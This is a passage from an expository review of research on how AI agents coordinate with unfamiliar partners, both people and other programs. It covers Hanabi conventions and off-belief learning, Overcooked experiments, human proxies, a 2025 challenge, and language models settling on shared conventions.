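| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief agents, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief agents, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
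| Off-belief agents, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The rule-based pairs had almost no gap mainly because they took few risks. In 82 per cent of their plays, the card was certain to fit, and four of the seven bots played only such cards. When the card was not certain to fit, the gap was −3.5 points for the rule-based pairs and +45.2 points for human pairs. The negative gap comes from one deliberately flawed bot that plays cards with as little as a 25 per cent chance of fitting.

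Off-belief agents took greater literal risks at higher levels, but they failed less often from level 2 onwards than at level 1. Level 1 agents still show a small gap, even though they read hints literally, because their partners choose useful hints, which breaks the second condition.

People in human pairs also seem to have used the cues when choosing which card to play. On turns when they played a card, the safest one in their hand, judged by literal information, would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time. The cards they chose were about four percentage points riskier by that measure but failed only 5.3 per cent of the time. They tended to choose recently hinted cards, but that alone doesn't explain their success, since always playing the most recently hinted card would have failed 26.7 per cent of the time. Fukushima and colleagues caution that such records can't show whether players read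 hints as instructions or follow fixed rules that their partners have adapted to.

### Three machine partners

The people in Eger and colleagues' study played each game with one of three machine partners, chosen at random. Outer gives hints that add information the person lacks. Intentional works out what the person should do with each card and chooses hints accordingly. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

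| Partner | Failures predicted for people | Actual failures | Gap in points | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.2 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 2.9 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three, but they failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Two participants made over half of the human plays, so the averages depend heavily on them. But the difference also appears within individuals, since all 22 people who played at least three games with both Outer and Full had a larger gap with Full.

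Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards than hints from Full or Intentional. But only 43.5 per cent of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57 to 59 per cent for the other two. When people played a card right after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for the other two. Many people probably took a hint as an invitation to play, but Outer's hints were not always invitations. So a hint can convey more literal information and still be less useful to a partner who reads more into it.

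A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Full and Intentional can't be ranked by the gap, because their order changes if each participant counts equally, but games with Intentional scored much higher. Full played uncertain cards based on its reading of people's hints. The gap on its own plays was +16.9 points, but 15.4 per cent of them failed. Intentional played almost only cards that were certain to be playable, so the gap on its own plays was zero and they almost never failed.

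### Hints that point to a different card

Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays by situation to find out where the gap comes from. The table compares the human pairs with level-5 agents. Some plays in the last two rows also count as "hinted earlier".

| Situation of the played card | Share of level-5 plays | Level-5 gap | Share of human plays | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has just named its colour | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
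| Partner has just named its rank | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| Hinted earlier | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| Colour hint has just pointed to another card | 0.3% | +13.7 | 2.6% | +61.3 |
| Rank hint has just pointed to another card | 0.2% | +10.3 | 1.3% | +41.1 |

Three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from the first situation, where people do equally well. People exceed every agent level by the widest margin when a hint points to a card other than the one they play, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference. In 193 plays, a person responded to a colour hint about one card by playing another that no hint had pointed to, a pattern that matches the finesse. Going by literal information, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did.

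Such plays are too rare to explain most of the human gap. Multiplying each share by its gap shows that indirect reference contributes about 2 of the 26 points. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that people and agents otherwise behave alike, and that where they share conventions, people are no closer to level 5 than to level 2. But they identify the shared conventions by leaving out 11 of 21 situations in which people had a larger gap than every agent level. The comparison therefore can't show that people resemble the agents in everything except indirect reference.

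In the first five turns, the gap was 18.3 points for people and 6.8 for level-5 agents, but both reached nearly 40 in the middle of the game. The level-5 agents' gap grew because they took literal risks more often in mid-game, while their failure rate stayed about the same throughout.

Cues can remain useful after the turn in which they are given. The largest gap for level 5, 62.2 points, came from cards that the agents knew only by colour and had held for at least one turn before playing. The original hint may have kept its meaning, or the lack of a warning from the partner in the meantime may have confirmed that the card was safe.

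This approach can also identify which cue fails when partners don't match. When a level-5 agent plays a card immediately after a colour hint from a copy of itself, the play fails about 1 per cent of the time. The failure rate rises to 13.3 per cent when the hint comes from a level-1 agent, which doesn't use colour as a signal to play. The mixed pair averages 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level-1 agents average together.

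### Blocking the agents' cues

A situation with a large gap may still have little effect on the score if players can easily do without it. Fukushima and Puphal therefore blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the level-5 gap. Whenever an agent was about to make one of these plays, it had to take its next-best action instead. Every version of the experiment used the same 1,000 decks.

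Any frequent interruption lowers the score, even one unrelated to conventions, so as a control the program also blocked plays at random, about as often as it had blocked particular types. Blocking the largest type, which made up 12.6 per cent of plays, lowered the score by 0.39 points, while equally frequent random blocking lowered it by 0.27. Only the difference of 0.12 points was specific to the cue, and its uncertainty range includes zero.

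| Plays blocked | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Each of the eight types separately, losses added up | 0.77 |
| All eight types together | 1.84 |

Fukushima and Puphal attribute the difference to substitution, since an agent can often make a blocked play a turn later. When they blocked only the largest type, delayed plays rose from 1.5 to 5.9 per cent of all plays. Blocking several types at once leaves fewer alternatives, but the gap still fell only from 21.3 to 14.3 points.

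Some of the extra loss could come from how often the joint block disrupted play. It was more frequent than any of the random blocks, and frequent disruption might do disproportionate harm whatever it blocks. Extrapolating from the random blocks, Fukushima and Puphal estimate that 0.81 of the 1.84 points were specific to the cues. The agents also had no chance to retrain. The experiment can't measure the value of indirect reference, because the agents hardly use it.

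### Human players with taught conventions

The human pairs were not typical Hanabi players, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, including the finesse. Even near-strangers, who had played only one game together and at most two each in the sample, had a gap of 22.1 points. They probably arrived with a shared system, so their success doesn't show that people without one could work out the same cues during play.

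The people in Eger and colleagues' study came from a different population and used a different interface, so the gap of about 10 points between human pairs and people with machine partners can't be attributed to the partners alone. Some players in the human records may also have exchanged information outside the game, which would break the third condition.

Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in a second set of games, which Dizdarević and colleagues had collected. The overall gap was 27.6 points, and the gaps in different situations correlated at 0.97 with those in the first set. But these games came from the same website, so they confirm how this community plays but provide little evidence about other players.

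The gap doesn't measure skill either. Human pairs have a larger gap than Level-5 agents, but they average 18.52 points under strict scoring and the agents average 24.16. Scores also depend on which cards players discard, how they use their hints and how often they lose all three lives. One in five of the human games ended that way and scored zero.

Programs that imitate people may miss the rarer cues. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level-5 partner. When it played its newest card right after a hint about that card's colour, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly larger than level 5's. But when a colour hint had pointed to another card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. A level-5 partner rarely intends such hints, so even a perfect imitation of a person might have failed with this partner. Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies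 learned from 147,621 games and had further training. Fukushima and Puphal did not test whether those proxies preserve indirect reference.

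## Partners who bring their own conventions

Other-play, high-entropy training and off-belief learning are all meant to keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's play. But people have habits of their own, so other researchers prepare agents for those habits by training the agents with imitations of people or with many different partners.

### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information to share, but they still have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

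Self-play had already produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it might not work as well in cooperative games. An agent that expects a perfect opponent in a two-player competitive game can only gain when the opponent blunders, but an agent that expects a perfect partner in a cooperative game can do badly when the partner blunders. In their example, an agent takes a branch that scores 8 if its partner responds well, and gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner doesn't.

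The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the records in half, and trained a separate imitator on each half. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for people in the tests. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population, and agents trained with the first imitator.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test imitator, they struggled to score as well as a plain imitator did with that partner. Agents that had trained with a different imitator did much better, but still scored lower than an agent that had trained with the test imitator itself, so part of the remaining loss came from differences between the two imitators.

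Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator outscored both others in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the imitator could not do.

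Some of the failures look like clashes of convention. In a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, a self-play agent usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Other failures involved no competing convention. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents only ever used the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent, which had never needed that pot, stood waiting for soup from the top one.

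### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practice with an imitator helps only because imitators are erratic and expose the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since a planning program that can handle any situation also did badly with the imitator. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

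*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, starting with a variant of the light-bulb game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, depending on the animal. Bob can therefore tell which animal Alice saw from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button she presses. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with unfamiliar Alices, because they had learned only about the bulbs their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who acted randomly was right with every partner.

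In the original Overcooked kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play. They then trained ten more by self-play, but at intervals they had all the agents in this second group play each other, saved every tenth position, and used the saved positions as starting points for further self-play. The agents in the second group therefore practiced in situations that unfamiliar partners create, although they never learned from games with those partners.

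| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with saved positions | Cross-play with saved positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. It is weaker in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but the gap fell only from 118 points to 71. Carroll and colleagues saw agents in that kitchen stick to one direction of travel, so a clash of conventions may explain part of the remaining gap.

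The experiment also has a weakness, because the saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that later took the test. If many of those positions had, say, onions waiting on a particular counter, all ten agents would have practised using that counter and might have developed the same habits. Testing them with agents that had contributed no positions would have separated the effect of familiarity with the positions from the effect of shared habits. Since the partners were all machines, the experiment also doesn't show how much of people's trouble with self-play agents came from unfamiliar positions or from differing habits.

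Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which familiarity should not be enough. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and only one of the two can see the sign that shows which recipe to make. The kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, at a small penalty. In Test-Time Protocol, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. In Demo Cook, there is no button or feedback, so the uninformed cook must work out the recipe from what the partner puts in the pot.

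Self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 points with their own partners in these kitchens. The table shows cross-play scores, which can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with saved positions | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
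| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the recordings, self-play agents used codes such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and unfamiliar partners responded by stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. Saved positions did little to prevent this, except in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where they tripled the score. Gessler and colleagues expected agents trained with off-belief learning to press the button in Grounded Coordination, but did not test this.

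### Practice with many partners

The last column of the table shows Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* to avoid collecting human games. Researchers train self-play agents from different random starting points, save copies of each at several stages of training, and then train one more agent to get the highest average score it can with the whole collection. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners. In the original Overcooked, this agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a human proxy, both with unfamiliar programs and with people. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

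This agent is a best response to its training partners, but that can be a poor way to play when the partners use many private codes. Suppose half the teams in a collection for the light-bulb game use each of the two codes. A Bob who trains with all the Alices sees a lit bulb as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns to quit for 0.5. Fully trained Alices never remove the wall, so he gets little practice at naming an animal he can see. An Alice who trains with all the Bobs earns 0 on average with the bulb. She could earn 5 by removing the wall, but only if these Bobs name the animal, which they have also had little practice doing. If they don't, she does best to quit. Alice and Bob are then each playing the best response to their training partners, and neither tries to communicate, although together they could earn 5.

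The early copies reduce this problem, because half-trained agents still remove the wall now and then. A different problem arises when most teams in a collection happen to choose the same code. If ten teams each settle on a code at random, at least eight of them will share one about 11 per cent of the time. Alice's best response is to adopt the majority's code whenever more than three in four of her partners share it, so she will adopt it here and then earn −10 with half of the strangers she meets.

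In longer games, an agent with memory can work out which code its partner is using and follow it. But it can only recognize codes like those it has practised with, and a small collection of partners can't cover many of the 3.6 million codes for ten states. The results in Gessler and colleagues' kitchens are consistent with this. Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive average score in every kitchen, but its agents never scored more than 46 points with strangers, and only 22 to 95 even with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues note that they used a fairly small collection of partners, and that a copy of the agent is also an unfamiliar partner.

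Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, object that nothing in Fictitious Co-Play makes the partners differ from each other. Their method trains two agents together. At the start of each game, one of them, the specializer, receives a random number z that stands for a style of play. The other, the accommodator, has to guess z from what it sees. Both receive

game reward + λ log q(z | o)

where q(z | o) is the probability that the accommodator gives to the correct style after observing o, and λ sets how much the guess counts. The specializer therefore learns styles that are easy to tell apart and still score well, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. After training, only the accommodator plays with strangers.

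With four styles, ten separately trained agents in the light-bulb game all earned 5 with each other. Alice has four actions, so the easiest way to reveal her style was to give each style its own action. The bulb then carried no information about the animal, and Bob learned to guess only when she removed the wall. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs still misunderstood each other. The good result depended on having as many styles as actions, and a designer could not match the two so neatly in a larger game.

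Lucas and Allen paired 128 Hanabi agents trained with nine methods and ran 2,500 games for each pairing. The last column of the table covers partners whose training methods were not designed to prepare them for playing with strangers.

| Training method | Self-play | Same method, separate run | Other methods | Plain self-play methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | not applicable |
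| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Any-Play scored highest with agents trained by other methods, though only by about a point. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised cross-play between separate runs by more than four points but did not improve scores with agents trained by other methods. Off-belief agents were the most consistent with each other and the worst partners for everyone else. These averages depend on the mix of agents tested, and 98 of the 128 came from variants of the Simplified Action Decoder, including the 24 trained with Any-Play, while only five came from off-belief learning.

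### Which partner people prefer

Hu and colleagues tested an other-play bot with 20 people, but compared it only with a self-play bot and only by score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, the rule-based program, and also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, in balanced order, without knowing which was which.

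Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly. But when participants compared the two directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and more reliable, and felt it understood them better. They even judged it the better Hanabi player. Only the ratings of mental workload favored neither agent, and comments suggest that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One participant complained about its response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

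Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced with the game rated the other-play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner they can't predict. They also point out that other-play prepares an agent for partners who have reasoned about meeting strangers, whereas human players usually talk about conventions before a game and review their mistakes afterwards.

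The study is too small to establish that the two partners were equally good, and it tested one agent of each kind with decks that varied from game to game. It does show that a team's score can be a poor predictor of whether people will want to keep the partner. Score and preference can also agree, as in Overcooked, where Strouse and colleagues had found that people preferred the agent with the highest scores.

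A program can also use the reasoning that people bring to conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful, and infer more than the words state. Liang and colleagues (2019) used this principle to write a rule-based Hanabi program, Implicature AI. It can choose a hint by predicting what a person will infer from its pointing out one card and not another. According to Siu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, it averaged 18.9 points with a copy of itself and about 15 with people, and people were more likely to take it for a human. Other-play had averaged about 24 with a copy and 15.75 with people. The studies differ in their players and conditions, but they suggest that a program whose hints follow reasoning people already use can score five points lower with a copy of itself and still do almost as well with people.

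### How human proxies work

Many researchers use human proxies because experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. The simplest kind learns to predict what a person did next in recorded games. It has trouble in positions the records don't cover, and one mistake tends to lead to more such positions. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers had them take a random action whenever this happened.

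Dizdarević and colleagues added a second stage of training for the Hanabi proxies in their challenge. They began with imitators trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them by self-play. To keep the proxies from inventing conventions of their own, the training minimized

(1 − λ) L + λ D

where L is the ordinary learning loss and D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. When the researchers left out the second term, the resulting agents were weak or no longer fitted human play.

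The second stage mattered most with three players. The two imitators had scored zero in 66 and 76 per cent of their games, while the finished proxies scored zero in less than half a per cent. The proxies also stayed close to human play in several respects. In two-player games they predicted the human player's next action 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitators. They gave hints about as often as people did, and knew roughly as much about the cards they played.

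Such averages can hide a lack of variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the shares of cooking and delivering done by imitators and by people in three Overcooked kitchens. The imitators did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so an agent could do well with them and still fail with some people. Dizdarević and colleagues describe their proxies as a mixture of playing styles, because people on hanab.live combine that community's conventions in different ways, but they have not yet tested the proxies with human partners.

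*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to get more varied training partners from few human games. It trains a model on simulated players to generate many different partners, then adjusts the model with human data and trains with the more human-like partners it can generate.

### The 2025 challenge

Entrants to the challenge may use 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The organizers keep the proxies and the rest of the records private, and each entrant gets one run of 1,000 games. The table shows average strict scores with the proxies.

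| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by restrained self-play | released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
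| Imitation only | released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator | all games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | all games | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning used no human games, yet it did better than every method that used the small set. The level-5 agents that averaged 5.2 points with Lucas and Allen's outsiders came from the same training series. The most likely reason for the difference is that off-belief learning's conventions happen to overlap with those of the hanab.live players. Both use a colour hint to mark a card as playable, while agents trained by self-play may use it for almost anything.

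Other-play averaged 13.91, but its median score was 19. It did reasonably well in at least half of its games, and many of the others probably ended at or near zero. The median for off-belief learning was 22, close to its average.

In Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play scored about seven points less than off-belief learning, even though it trained with 144 partners (four saved copies of each of 36 agents). Hanabi is a much harder test for Fictitious Co-Play than Overcooked is, because practice with a few dozen private codes does little to prepare an agent for the code that people use.

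### Playing Hanabi in words

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3D2, an agent that receives the game as text. Most Hanabi agents receive the position as a long string of ones and zeros whose layout changes with the number of players. R3D2's text lists the tokens, the stacks, the visible cards and the hints so far, and each possible action is also a phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". A small pretrained language model turns the text and the phrases into numbers. R3D2 estimates each action's value by combining its phrase with what the agent has seen so far, so it can handle any number of actions.

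R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play. One version trained only on two-player games, and another on games with two to five players. Sudhakar and colleagues compared them with an ordinary self-play agent, an other-play agent and an off-belief agent, using three training runs of each. The two-player scores below are averages over individual pairs. The diagonal covers only pairs from separate runs.

| | Self-play | Other-play | Off-belief | R3D2, two players | R3D2, two to five |
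|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Other-play | | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Off-belief | | | 24.1 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| R3D2, two players | | | | 23.7 | 22.1 |
| R3D2, two to five | | | | | 20.7 |

Two-player R3D2 agents from separate training runs worked together as well as copies of the same agent did, although they were trained without other-play or an unusually high entropy bonus. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes the symmetry between colours easier to learn, since two equivalent positions differ in only a few words.

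They also conclude that R3D2 cooperates well with other kinds of agents, but the scores support this only modestly. R3D2 was the best outside partner for off-belief agents, at 10.8 points, but that is less than half of what either scores with its own kind. With self-play and other-play agents it averaged about 7, while those two averaged 15.4 with each other. The more general version can switch between games with different numbers of players, which is an advance, but it still cooperates poorly with partners trained by other methods.

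### Probing a partner and following its gaze

An agent that only learns to follow its partner's convention will also follow a bad one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), which describes a three-stage training method, compares this problem to that of a new chef, who could fit in with the kitchen's routine or, if their colleagues are able to change, suggest a better one.

1. They train a collection of self-play agents that each follow one fixed convention, and group together those that score well with each other.
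2. They train a second set of agents to adapt, but each only to some of these conventions.
3. The final agent practises with both sets. It doesn't know which kind of partner it has, so it learns to try a better convention first and to give way if the partner doesn't follow.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in a 20-round matching game, a game in which two players must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated workshop. The table shows the results, as percentages of a reference score, for the cases where every convention had a different value. The best competing method differs from row to row.

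| Game | Partner | Best competing method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching | adaptive | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Workshop | fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Workshop | adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the workshop, competing agents often waited for an adaptive partner to commit first, while the partner waited for them. ConventionPlay broke this deadlock, but it was at a disadvantage with partners who would not change convention. In the matching game, it spent three to six rounds testing a partner who would only follow the least valuable convention, while most other methods spent one to three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with such partners at 0 to 5 per cent, but it was larger in a version of the workshop where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 in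 that version, and the best competitor scored 81.3.

Whether probing pays depends on how long the partners will stay together. Suppose they have T rounds, the partner's current convention earns v per round, a better one would earn V, and the agent earns nothing during k rounds of probing. If the partner can switch with probability p, probing is worthwhile when

p > kv / [(T − k)(V − v)]

Consider an agent that spends four of 20 rounds probing whether its partner can switch to a convention that scores twice as much. Probing raises the agent's expected score only if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the partner can switch. If there are only eight rounds, four rounds of probing can't raise the expected score.

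Benintendi and colleagues instead used joint-attention agents, which see what their partner's network is attending to, so they can settle on a choice during the game. In a foraging task where two agents must collect the same apple together, these agents scored 0.46 with their own partners and 0.45 with strangers, while ordinary self-play agents scored 0.36 and 0.23. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, they averaged 132 points with strangers, compared with 125 for high entropy and 117 for other-play, although the two cooks' fields of view overlapped only about two thirds of the time. The method works by widening the channel, and it needs a detector for relevant objects during training. Nobody has yet tried it with people, who cannot show a program their attention in this form.

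### Avoiding conventions or learning them

Sriraman and colleagues consider the search for convention-free play unrealistic when people are involved. People don't always choose what an independent reasoner would, and they often follow conventions from their own history. Other-play and off-belief learning are designed for a first meeting, where an agent has no history to learn from. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an agent can learn about its partners, and whether it can do so in time.

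The challenge gives the best available estimate of how much learning from human records helps. A best response to an imitator averaged 19.41 points when the imitator had learned from 1,858 games, and 22.59 when it had learned from all 101,096. Off-belief learning, which used no human games, averaged 21.04. At least with these methods, human records therefore start to give better results than off-belief learning somewhere between 1,858 and 101,096 games, and their largest advantage so far is about a point and a half. With three players, the larger set of records raised the score by almost seven points, but that comparison didn't include an off-belief agent.

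These records are useful only because the next partner comes from the same community. A team that invented its own code leaves no such records, so an agent has to learn the code by playing with the team. Nekoei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, urged researchers to study this case as well as first meetings between partners.

How much contact an agent needs depends on how many conventions are still possible and how clearly each game rules some out. In the ten-round version of the light-bulb game, one round is enough. A receiver learning an unknown code for ten equally likely states, who finds out the right answer after every round, needs about 19 rounds on average to see nine states and infer the last. ConventionPlay takes a few rounds because its agents have already practised with the possible conventions. In Hanabi, the meaning of a hint can depend on the whole position,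 and nobody tells the players afterwards what it meant. Cui and colleagues' off-belief agents gained only a little from 3,200 recorded games with a particular partner.

In most of these experiments, only one side adapts. The proxies in the challenge can take account of a partner's earlier actions, but their policies do not change from game to game. People can learn much faster. In Carroll and colleagues' study, users learned within a single game where a self-play agent would keep trying to walk, and they stepped aside. The agent trained with a fixed imitator could not make use of such learning, because it had never had a partner who learned.

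## Language models as partners

Most of the learning agents described so far needed millions of practice games. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can start from a written description of the rules. Two models from different companies can therefore play a game together even if neither has practised it.

The text also gives the players the meanings of words, which the payoffs leave out. Other-play treats "cat" and "dog" as interchangeable, but a reader knows that they mean different things and may find that one goes better with a light that is on. Two models that have picked up the same associations from similar text can use the words as focal points, but if their associations differ, each may confidently follow its own.

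### Do models find the same things salient?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. The three instructions were to pick any answer, to guess what a partner would pick, and to try to give the same answer as a partner.

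The measure of success is the chance that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. For example, if 60 per cent of players choose one of five options and the rest spread evenly over the other four, two players agree about 40 per cent of the time, for a score of 2.

The models agreed with each other more than people did when the instruction was just to pick. When the task was to guess or coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. This suggests that the models' agreement comes largely from shared default answers. People have more varied tastes, but they can set them aside when they need to match someone.

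Longer reasoning did not clearly help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists, so picking the first option would not lead two players to the same answer. Changing the prompt worked better. Agreement rose to the human level or above when they asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.

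### Populations of models that settle on a name

Models can also learn from each other during play. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies of a model played the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. In the standard version, 24 agents chose among ten letters. The program paired agents at random, and each agent in a pair won 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds. The prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a population.

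The experiment used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of each model settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. With the full alphabet, every population chose A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But populations also favoured some letters over others when individual agents had no initial preference between them. The table follows a Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M.

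| Round | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are not significantly different from an even split. The bias in the third round comes from how the agent responds to its history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched, so a small lead for M grows as more agents encounter it. Testing a single agent for favourite letters before the game would not have revealed this bias.

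Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. They cite human experiments in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter even switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

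Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They point out that after a success, the simulation cuts an agent's list of names to the matching one, which makes repetition trivial. They also suspect that the models learned the outcome from published research. They showed 14 models the game's description, ten times each. Most recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

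In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the list rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked models whether they faced one partner or a population, and every answer was one partner. With one partner, the best strategy is to stick to the first successful name, but if models in a population did this, different pairs would use different names. The models must therefore have adjusted to what they encountered.

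Knowledge of the research could still explain why the agents look for agreement, but not which letter they choose, since the research doesn't favour one. For meetings between strangers, the more serious limitation is that every population consisted of copies of one model. Populations built from different models may settle on different letters, as separate clusters of people did in Centola and Baronchelli's ring.

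### "Natural" readings of a light bulb

Hayler and colleagues paired models from different developers. They told each model that its partner might come from another developer and asked it to play so that such pairs would score well. In the light-bulb game, an Alice who follows this request should remove the wall for a sure 5 points.

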